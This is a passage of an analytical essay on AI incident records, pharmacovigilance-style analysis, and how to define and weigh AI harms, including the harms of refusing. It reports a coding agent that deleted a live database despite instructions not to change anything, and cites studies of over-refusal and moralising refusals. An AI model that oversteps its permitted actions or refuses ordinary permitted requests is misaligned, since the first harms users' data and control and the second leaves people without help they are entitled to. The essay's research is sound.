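| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
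| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Broadly the same as SB 53 | 72 hours |

A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot could be a serious incident in Europe, where one death is enough, even if the AI contributed only indirectly. But it would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident in California, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

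The public will see little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, and its emergency services office need only publish an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the infrastructure for collecting, analysing and distributing such reports at scale did not yet exist. A bill then before the US Congress, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and set up voluntary federal reporting.

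### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Incident databases list cases but not the number of people who used each product safely. Suppose ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had the world's average suicide rate, which is about 9 per 100,000 a year. About 72,000 users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have discussed their plans with it. We therefore can't tell from a few dozen lawsuits whether ChatGPT raises the number of suicides, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged. Collision counts for robotaxis have the same problem, because a company that drives more miles will have more collisions even if its cars are just as safe.

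The databases also depend on what journalists cover and what editors search for. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that media-reported cases are likely a small fraction of the total. In mid-2026 Atherton noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. The search preserved cases that the international press had ignored, but it doesn't show whether Kosovo has more of this kind of harm than its neighbours. The database had added 108 entries in the three months to January (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The rise to 148 is weak evidence that harm increased, since some of the new entries concern events from years earlier.

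Duplicate entries inflate the totals. The OECD monitor has two entries from 1 December 2026 that apparently describe the same breach. One covers an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks, and the other covers AI-powered attacks that disrupted Canadian government services, along with an unrelated British test. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events. A lawsuit that produces news for three years could therefore appear many times. The AI Incident Database relies on its editors to prevent duplicates. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editors add the regulator's notice to the original entry.

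AI's role in causing harm is often doubtful even when the harm is clear. The OECD monitor lists the exposure of 507 people's personal data in South Korean parole records as an incident. According to the entry, people got past the masking with "AI tools and simple copy-paste methods". If copying and pasting was enough, the names would have been exposed without any AI, and the case would probably fail the test that Atherton and McGregor give their editors. The monitor also classified a lawsuit by parents against Google as an incident, although a lawsuit alone does not show that harm occurred. The model's explanation was that the event involved "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)".

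Severity varies just as widely. The AI Incident Database has one entry each for a system that skipped and mispronounced names at an Arizona graduation, an automated moderation system that reportedly banned more than 8,000 Discord users by mistake, and a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Counting entries would give these events equal weight. The OECD monitor even labelled the British test an incident, although OpenAI's models had broken into a simulated network and no real organisation had lost anything.

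Some of these differences come from the lack of a shared definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus on what counts as an AI "incident" as of July 2025.

### How drug regulators use imperfect reports

Drug regulators' records of harm have had the same flaws for decades. Around 1960, thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy, caused severe limb defects in thousands of children. Governments responded by setting up systems for reporting suspected side effects. In the United States, doctors and patients may report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and manufacturers must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days. The FDA warns that a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the event, and that the reports can't show how common a reaction is. Duplicate reports are common, publicity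 brings in more reports, and most reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median underreporting rate of 94%.

Regulators nonetheless get useful warnings from these reports by comparing them with one another. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}$$

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to a particular reaction, and *b* is the number that link it to other reactions. *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio of at least 2 deserves attention if there are at least three cases and a statistical test suggests that chance is unlikely to explain it.

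The same calculation would work for chatbots, even if we don't know how many people use them. Suppose a database has 200 reports about one chatbot, 20 of which mention delusions, and 1,000 reports about other AI products, 25 of which mention delusions. The shares are 10% and 2.5%, so the ratio is 4.

But the ratio depends on what else is in the database. If editors add 500 reports about political deepfakes, as might happen after a search like Atherton's, the second share falls to 25 in 1,500, or 1.7%, and the ratio rises to 6, although nobody has reported another delusion. Drug regulators try to limit such distortions by comparing similar drugs or leaving out reports that arrived after a burst of publicity. They treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as a finding that the drug is dangerous.

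### Grading causation

Drug-safety specialists also grade how likely a drug is to have caused a particular reaction. One widely used method, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, adds up points for the answers to ten questions. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Four of the questions can be adapted to a man who developed delusions while using a chatbot:

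| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the delusions begin after he started using it? | +2 | −1 |
| Did they ease when he stopped? | +1 | 0 |
| Did they return when he started again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused them? | −1 | +2 |

If the delusions began after he started using the chatbot and eased when he stopped, but he was also sleeping three hours a night, he would score 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, which makes the chatbot a possible cause. If the delusions also came back when he returned to the chatbot, and his doctors could find no other explanation, he would score 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7, which makes it a probable cause.

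Such a grade is still a human judgement, but the grader makes it after the outcome and has to state which facts support it. A diary showing that the delusions began a month before he first used the chatbot, for example, would change the grade.

The method works badly for suicide because nobody can observe whether the person recovers after they stop using the chatbot. Most people who die by suicide also have other possible causes in their lives. On these four questions, a death would typically score 2 for timing and lose 1 for another possible cause, so the chatbot would rate only as a possible cause.

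Reports are best at revealing harms that are otherwise rare. Doctors connected thalidomide with limb defects because they otherwise almost never saw such defects. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but heart attacks are common, so individual cases among its users didn't stand out. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Suicide and insomnia are also common among people who have never used a chatbot, so a chatbot's effect on them would be hard to detect from reports. A new and distinctive kind of delusion, centred on the chatbot itself, would be easier to detect.

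### What AI records would need

A drug report names a product whose composition stays the same, along with the dose and the dates, but an AI record may give only a name such as "ChatGPT". Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, so records from 2022 and 2026 may use the same name for different systems. Useful records would give the model version, when the person used it and for how long. Developers have this information, and they could also publish how many people used each version, which would let researchers calculate rough rates as well as ratios.

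Records would also need common terms for harms and their severity. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary, so the same reaction gets the same code whether it is reported in Denmark or Japan. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), from the European standards body ETSI, makes a start on this for AI by setting out a common way of describing incidents.

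Better forms won't help if the people who know about an incident don't fill them in. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests a mandatory repository under federal oversight, which would give investigators first-hand reports they could follow up. It also suggests a channel that removes names, so that engineers could report failures without fear. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because they already collect data on software vulnerabilities and companies object less. Starting there may be easiest, but it would miss most harm to ordinary users, including insomnia, delusions and suicide.

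Hospitals could start collecting these records without waiting for developers. If psychiatric wards asked every new patient about chatbot use over the previous three months, researchers could compare use among patients admitted with delusions and similar patients admitted for other reasons. Dated chat logs, which patients could choose to share, would help show whether the delusions or the heavy use came first.

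## Can harmlessness be defined by harms that have occurred?

With good enough records of harm, developers could define a harmless assistant as one that avoids the kinds of answers that have hurt people. Raters' opinions of an answer would then matter only as predictions of whether it would hurt someone. Developers who discouraged the wrong answers could discover their mistake from later cases.

### From records to a target

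Developers would begin by sorting recorded harms into types, such as fraud or self-harm. They would weight each type by how often it happens and how severe it is, then work out which answers contribute to the heaviest types and train the assistant to avoid them. For a reply *y*, the expected harm is

$$H(y) = \sum_k P(k \mid y)\, s_k$$

Here *P*(*k* | *y*) is the chance that the reply leads to a harm of type *k*, and *s<sub>k</sub>* is the severity of that harm. Suppose a reply about loans leads one user in 10,000 into a serious scam with a severity of 5, and one in 1,000 into a small loss with a severity of 0.2. Its expected harm is 0.0005 + 0.0002 = 0.0007. Developers would compare this with the expected harm of other possible replies.

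A model would still have to estimate these chances before anyone used the reply, but outcomes could show that the estimates were wrong, so the target would be anchored to physical reality.

Sorting recorded harms by type is the easiest part of using them to define harmlessness. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which reclassifies cases from the AI Incident Database. Of 1,498 incidents, 567 involve malicious actors, 314 involve failures and limitations of the AI system, 243 involve discrimination and toxicity, and 196 involve misinformation. Only 24 involve socioeconomic or environmental harm.

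Weighting harms is harder because severity levels aren't quantities. The tracker rates severity from 1 to 5, but a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so the paper uses the levels only to rank severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, needed actual quantities for a test about teenagers' mental health, so they consulted experts and converted clinical levels of 0, 1, 2 and 3 into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one type of harm has 60 cases at level 1 and another has 15 cases at level 3. Multiplying cases by level puts the milder type first, 60 to 45, but using the converted weights puts it second, 6 to 15.

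Tracing harms back to answers is the hardest step, because many harms don't come from a single answer. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them, often through deepfakes, and most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI persona. The paper points out that such a relationship can end in harm without any one message crossing a safety threshold. A target for cases like this would have to score whole conversations, or a user's whole history with the product.

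### How the list differs from current safety tests

Developers usually test harmlessness with benchmarks whose categories come from laws, company policies and expert opinion. AIR-Bench, an example given in *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), takes 314 risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 tested only risks their designers had defined in advance. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels.

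Le Jeune and colleagues drew up a list of ten types of hazard from reported incidents. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 well-documented conversations with chatbots and similar text systems. False or invented information was the most common type, at more than a third of cases. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, has 14 categories, including violent crime, weapons, hate and sexual content. It covers some kinds of false statement, such as defamation and false claims about elections, but has no category for false information in general.

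This is a real gap, but *RealHarm* isn't a good guide to how much it matters. Le Jeune and colleagues, who work for a company that tests AI systems, counted harm to the organisation running the chatbot. In almost 90% of incidents, the main harm was to the organisation's reputation. Their count would therefore include a rude reply that went viral but not bad medical advice that nobody publicised.

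*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) measured a related mismatch. It compared 869 cases in the AI Incident Database with 967 risks from research frameworks and about 37,000 mentions of risk in developers' documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A language model sorted most of the material into the same set of categories.

| Category | Recorded incidents | Researchers' risks | Developers' risks |
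|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | 0.6% |

Most of the developers' remaining mentions concerned bias and technical failures, which made up about 81% of all developer mentions but 51% of incidents. Developers therefore seem to neglect fraud and manipulation. The comparison is rough, though, because a framework can list five environmental risks and one fraud risk without implying that the environment is five times as important.

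A mismatch can also occur because the collection of incidents includes irrelevant cases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) checked an expert list of security risks in language models against a large set of incidents. More than a third of the incidents fell outside the list's scope, including some, such as facial recognition errors, that it was never meant to cover. A developer who defined harmlessness for a text assistant using every kind of AI incident would likewise give too much weight to deepfakes.

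How often people make each kind of request can change which kinds to prioritize, even when a benchmark has the right categories. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of test requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Two of their published results don't match their formula, so the last column below is recalculated from their inputs.

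| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Expected unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The refusal rates for self-harm and sexual content differ by only 13 percentage points, but the model would answer about 800 times as many sexual requests as self-harm requests. Self-harm would still be the bigger problem if an answer about it did 1,000 times as much damage on average as an answer to a sexual request. Harm records, unlike refusal rates, could help estimate the relative damage.

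### What experiments can add

Experiments can test whether the cause given in an incident record is correct. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the situation offline and varied whether the software's tests used the live database or a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs where the tests used the live database and in none of the 15 runs where they used a temporary one.

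Wang and colleagues built 108 such reconstructions of 96 incidents. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the suspected cause was absent, a baseline that news reports lack. In the wider collection of incidents, 62 of the 72 with real-world harm involved no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. This suggests a gap in safety tests that concentrate on attackers.

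Reconstruction only works for harm that has already happened. Researchers can instead measure what AI help with something dangerous achieves in a controlled setting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models whose safety classifiers were switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills that could be misused to make a virus.

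Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

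People with the models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. In an analysis they added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Models of that period scored very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts. Someone who judged the danger from those scores alone would probably have expected a larger effect than the trial found. The trial is therefore good evidence that a dangerous-looking answer can help less than it appears to, but weak evidence that such answers are safe, because newer models are much more capable, the participants were novices, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Where the possible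 harm is enormous, even a small increase in the chance of causing it could justify refusing.

### What an empty record allows

A record with no cases puts an upper limit on the rate of harm, but the limit can be surprisingly high. If each conversation has a chance *p* of causing a particular harm, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

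If a fraction *p* of conversations cause harm, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Seeing no cases therefore lets us rule out only rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After a million conversations without a case, the rate could still be about 3 per million. For an assistant that has 1.2 billion conversations a week, that would be 3,600 cases a week. To bring the limit down to one case a week, its developer would need 3.6 billion conversations without a case, which is all its traffic for three weeks.

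The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice every case. If chatbot harms went unreported as often as drug side effects, only about 6% of them would be recorded. No reports from a million conversations would then be consistent with anything from zero to 50 cases per million, or up to 60,000 a week.

Small safety tests cannot rule out much higher harm rates. Wang and colleagues calculate that a reconstruction with no harm in 15 runs could still have a harm rate of about 20%, and one with no harm in 30 runs could still have a rate of about 11%.

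### Harms that leave no record

A definition based only on recorded harms gives no weight to a harm that has never occurred, however severe it would be. Suppose some misuse of AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but there is a 99.5% chance that it would not happen in five years. The record would then be empty, as it almost certainly would be if the yearly risk were one in a million.

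Successful prevention also leaves fewer harms to record. Suppose assistants refuse 99% of requests for help with a certain kind of fraud, and the remaining 1% lead to ten recorded cases. Developers might conclude that the fraud is rare and relax the refusals, after which there could be 1,000 cases. They could correct for this by dividing the ten cases by the 1% of requests that got through, but that assumes the refused fraudsters would have succeeded just as often and didn't get help elsewhere. Hong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by switching off the safety classifiers, since a trial with them on would have measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

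Slow harms go unreported because they don't happen on a particular date. Li and colleagues note that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so a gradual loss of critical thinking among users is unlikely to appear. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks on researchers' lists but only 4% of incidents. The percentages alone are not enough to tell whether researchers exaggerate these harms or the databases miss them, though Rao and colleagues favour the second explanation. Trials and long-running surveys could provide better evidence. For example, when Zhao and colleagues had regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks, they detected a small fall in loneliness that would not have appeared in any incident report.

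### Near misses, precursors and models

Near misses, cases that could easily have ended in harm, can outnumber actual harms, so a danger may show up in them sooner. If bank staff stop 40 voice-clone scams, developers can respond before many people lose money. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions of an AI incident differ on whether unrealised harm counts. Estimating expected harms from near misses also requires knowing how often such cases end badly, which is easier to learn for bank fraud than for anything unprecedented.

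Precursor events are the steps that would have to come before a harm. Safety engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by combining the chances of each step. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to give full instructions, which it does in 1 in 1,000 attempts, the user to carry them out, which 1 in 20 could do, and other defences to fail, which happens 1 time in 10. The chance per attempt is

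$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

Researchers can test each of these figures without waiting for the catastrophe. Repeated attempts to get round a model's safeguards would help estimate the first, and laboratory trials would help estimate the second. But the steps may be linked, because a model that can guide a novice through the work might also help them get past the other defences. If those defences then failed half the time, the risk would be five times as high. The estimate also leaves out any route to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

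Exposure models help most with harms that are common but rarely reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats recorded cases as a minimum and suggests combining census data with surveys to estimate how many people face a particular risk. Yu and colleagues started from an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers had used generative AI for mental-health advice, and calculated that ChatGPT replied with too little empathy or understanding in about 100,000 conversations about self-injury each month. The figure depends on assumptions about how often teenagers have such conversations and on a language model's judgement of the replies. Yu and colleagues stress that it describes possible exposure, not the number of teenagers harmed.

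These methods let developers give weight to harms that have no record, but they weaken the connection to observed outcomes. Near misses are actual events, and researchers can check each step in a chain of precursors. They can't check the final estimate for a catastrophe in the same way, because the best test would be the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

### The harms of refusing

An assistant that refused every request would add almost nothing to the incident databases, but it could leave people worse off. Suppose 100,000 people ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. If the assistant answers, one person uses the information to hurt somebody, and five avoid poisoning themselves by accident. If it refuses, the attack doesn't happen, but the five accidents do. An incident database would probably include the attack, because a chatbot played a part in it. Hospitals would record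 the five poisonings as household accidents, with no mention of a chatbot. Developers who relied on the incident database would make the assistant refuse, and four more people would be hurt.

Unnecessary refusals are common in some systems. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested speech-input models with harmless requests that seemed harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that decline to help people get round a rule without considering whether the rule is fair or whether whoever imposed it had the authority to do so. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 16 models often refused in strongly moralising terms. The researchers think this wording could make people in sensitive situations feel ashamed. These studies examine the refusals but don't follow what happened to the people who needed help.

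Safety tests can also fail to measure what people lose when an AI refuses to help. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 of 40 benchmarks for AI agents measure only safety, so an agent that did nothing could score well on them. OpenAI has tried to reduce this loss by training models to give as much help as they safely can, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that this made answers more helpful and at least as safe, but it scored only the answers, not what people did with them.

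To measure the harm of refusing, developers could run trials on topics where answering and refusing both seem acceptable. For example, they could randomly assign some users who ask about mild side effects of common medicines to an assistant that answers and others to one that only tells them to see a doctor. A month later, they could ask both groups whether they had stopped taking a medicine they needed, visited a doctor or ended up in hospital. This would count injuries after an answer and after a refusal in the same way. Such a trial would be unethical for requests that could help someone kill many people, so developers could only estimate the harm of refusing those.

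## Does choosing which outcomes count bring agreement back in?

A trial that compared answering with refusing could count abandoned medicines, doctor's visits and hospital stays. But to say which assistant did less harm overall, someone would have to decide how many abandoned medicines are as bad as one hospital stay. This need to weigh outcomes against each other is the constructivist's best reply to any proposal to ground helpfulness or harmlessness in outcomes. It relies only on the weak form of constructivism, that people choose what to count, but the choice matters a great deal if it determines which assistant is judged less harmful.

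### Which outcomes, whose, and for how long

The standard chatbot helped the Turkish students on their practice problems but hurt them on their exam, so whether it was helpful depends on which result counts. When the outcome is measured also matters, since the breakup chatbot looked much more effective after a week than after a month.

Developers also have to decide whose outcomes count. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes the goals of an AI system's operator from those of society at large, which also cover effects on other people. Suppose an assistant helps a student write the application that wins the last place on a course, and another applicant loses out. A developer who counts only users would record a benefit, while one who counts both applicants might record no net benefit.

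Economists have a well-known result about combining people's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how AI researchers use a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that every person, and the AI system, has preferences consistent enough to express as numbers, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The value it places on an outcome *x* must then be a weighted sum of the values *U<sub>i</sub>* that individuals place on it:

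$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person she would turn out to be should assume she is equally likely to be anyone. That is an argument about fairness, and no measurement could confirm it.

### Two tutors and a weight

Suppose researchers test two AI tutors. Tutor A raises students' life satisfaction by 0.10 standard deviations and doesn't change their exam marks. Tutor B raises exam marks by 0.20 standard deviations and doesn't change their satisfaction. If satisfaction gets a weight of *w* and marks get the rest, the scores are

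$$S_A = 0.10\,w, \qquad S_B = 0.20\,(1-w)$$

The two are equal when *w* is two-thirds.

| Weight on satisfaction | Tutor A | Tutor B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.100 | B |
| 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.080 | B |
| 0.67 | 0.067 | 0.067 | Tie |
| 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.050 | A |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.020 | A |

A larger trial could change the weight at which the ranking flips. If A's true effect on satisfaction were 0.15, A would win at any weight above 0.57. But even a perfect trial wouldn't show whether the weight should be 0.5 or 0.75.

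Measuring both effects in standard deviations doesn't avoid the choice. Suppose B adds three marks on an exam where the standard deviation is 15 marks, which gives the 0.20 above. At a selective school, where students' marks are closer together and the standard deviation is 10, the same three marks would count as 0.30. The ranking would then flip at 0.75 instead of two-thirds, even though B had helped each student just as much. The conventions behind a helpfulness score can therefore matter more than those behind a thermometer, since choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is warmer.

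Researchers could ask people what weight to use. But if students on average favoured 0.75 and their parents favoured 0.50, researchers would choose A using the students' weight and B using the parents', and the survey wouldn't show whose answer to use. Researchers could instead estimate the effect of better marks on satisfaction later in life. But that would give satisfaction all the weight, because marks would count only for the satisfaction they bring.

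Some people may have no weight to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people can usually trade one value against another in a narrow task, such as quality against cost when buying groceries, but someone choosing between two careers may find the options incomparable. An assistant that assigned a weight anyway might steer her towards one career before she had formed a preference.

### Mixed claims

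The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, accepts that values enter this kind of research but denies that this makes it a matter of opinion. She calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being", and "Tutor A improves students' well-being" would also qualify.

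Researchers could try to remove the value judgement by making their claim conditional, as in "If well-being is life satisfaction, tutor A improves it." Alexandrova replies that they would still have to decide which conditions were worth studying. They can't adopt the local community's idea of well-being, because its members disagree. They also can't test every definition anyone has held, since those include knowledge of God and states of meditation.

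She also rejects leaving the values to philosophers and the facts to scientists. Value judgements come up throughout a study, such as when divorce researchers decide whether to measure only the early shock or also how people cope years later. Scientists also learn things that improve those judgements. Developmental psychologists, for instance, consider attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in institutions does to orphans.

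Alexandrova is most concerned that researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or may not notice that they have made a value judgement at all. She quotes a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

To guard against both, she proposes that researchers state the values behind their measures, check whether the result holds under the main rival views, and consult the people concerned if it doesn't. The ranking of the two tutors would fail that check. A real finding also failed it when Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that higher income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

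She models consultation on an exercise that Britain's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The Office published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing and whether the balance between subjective and objective measures was right. She would go further and bring together scholars of well-being, the researchers, the officials who use the results, and a representative sample of the people affected to discuss the options and try to agree.

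Such a procedure gives people a reason to trust that nobody has slipped in a contested value. It doesn't guarantee that they will choose well, and Alexandrova doesn't assume that well-being is whatever people say it is. It also may not settle how much weight each outcome should get. The statistics office dealt with disagreement among experts partly by including as many indicators as was practical. A school that listed both satisfaction and exam marks would still have to weigh one against the other when deciding which tutor to buy.

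### Do people's interests settle the choice?

Naturalists in ethics hold that facts about value are natural facts, which people can investigate much as they investigate anything else. If they are right, the question of which outcomes count also has right and wrong answers.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew everything about his body and situation, he would want himself to want clear fluids instead. On Railton's account, what is good for a person is roughly what he would want himself to seek if he had full information and reasoned without error. But the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and his better-informed self would only recognise those facts.

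These facts can also correct what people want. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better. Over several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, without needing to understand why they work.

A student might likewise have a correct weighting of satisfaction and marks, which is the one she would want herself to use if she knew how each would affect the rest of her life. Parents, a school board and the student herself could all get it wrong, but nobody can consult her fully informed self. Railton acknowledges that several options might be equally good for someone, and that we can't be sure how definite the informed person's wishes would be. His account of what is good for each student also doesn't specify how a school should weigh one student's good against another's.

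Richard Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* gives a reason to expect less conflict over weights. Boyd defines moral goodness by a cluster of goods that meet important human needs, such as friendship, control over one's own life and intellectual expression, and by the mechanisms that hold the cluster together. What people need is an empirical question. In moderation, the goods tend to support one another. Boyd thinks this is why moral theories that weight them differently still agree about most actual cases.

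Researchers could test whether the same is true of the tutors. Suppose that after two years, B's students had become 0.12 standard deviations more satisfied because of their better marks, while A's students had stayed at 0.10 with no gain in marks. B would then be ahead on both outcomes, so people wouldn't need to agree on how to weight them. If each tutor were still ahead on one outcome, Boyd could say that the question of which tutor is more helpful has no determinate answer, since he accepts that some moral questions have none. Both tutors would still be more helpful than one that lowered both satisfaction and marks.

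Critics deny that natural facts can settle what is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes G. E. Moore's 1903 objection that if someone defines goodness as whatever best promotes human welfare, we can still sensibly ask whether something that does so is good. We can also sensibly ask whether a rise in satisfaction really helped. Boyd's view allows for this because he treats a definition of goodness as something people discover, just as people could sensibly ask whether water was H<sub>2</sub>O before chemists discovered it.

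Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a harder problem with a thought experiment about Moral Twin Earth, a planet whose inhabitants use moral words much as we do but whose usage tracks different natural facts. Suppose "helpful" tracks satisfaction on Earth and achievement on Twin Earth. If the word refers to whatever facts guide its use, then people on Earth who call tutor A more helpful and people on Twin Earth who call tutor B more helpful could both be right, because they are talking about different things. Yet they seem to disagree about which tutor to build. According to *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons thought this undercut virtually every naturalist version of moral realism. The paper responds by treating "good" as a word that always applies to something as a member of a kind, as in "a good human being".

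In the case of the two tutors, the naturalist view is much more useful for explaining how a whole community could choose the wrong outcomes than for finding the right ones.

### Someone who knows what it will cost

Lonnie wants the wrong drink because he lacks information, but other people know the drawbacks of a choice and want it anyway. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her plan to look after her father at home. Good evidence shows that she will sleep less and be less satisfied with her life for years if she does this. She knows this and has decided to do it.

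An assistant rewarded for her life satisfaction would try to talk her into moving her father to a nursing home. That would be paternalism, or overriding a person's choice for her own good. Railton's theory doesn't clearly support it, because her fully informed self might still want her to look after her father, and he expects that people usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do. Even if she is sacrificing her own good for her father's, a workable plan would help her do what she set out to do, so helpfulness can't consist only in raising the user's measured welfare.

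Whether the plan helps her still depends on what happens, not on her opinion of it. If it leaves her father alone every Tuesday and he misses his heart medicine, it has failed, even if she liked it when she read it. The assistant should also correct any false belief behind her decision. If she expects to care for him for six months and his doctors expect six years, telling her is part of helping her.

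Asking her a year later whether she is glad she did it would give some evidence, but people's preferences adapt to their circumstances. An assistant rewarded for her later approval might even try to change her values to get it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant would help her make an informed choice and leave room for her values to change without manipulating them, rather than "optimize that person's life".

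Developers can include her autonomy in the target either as one more item in a weighted sum or as a limit on what the assistant may do. A large enough gain in satisfaction would justify overriding her under the weighted sum, but no gain would under the limit. Developers therefore have to choose the form of the target as well as its weights, and they can't determine the right form from a welfare measure alone.

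### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking all consequences. They propose that people instead negotiate standards for each role an AI system fills. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that training on human ratings already works somewhat like this. A rater who marks a reply as helpful or harmless is usually judging it against a standard for such replies, not reporting what she would want as a user.

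They don't think the majority of raters is always right about a standard. If most raters fail to notice antisemitic tropes, they write, a system trained on those ratings will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more say to the people the harm would affect most, partly because those people tend to know more about its effects. That argument assumes the harm has effects regardless of what the majority thinks.

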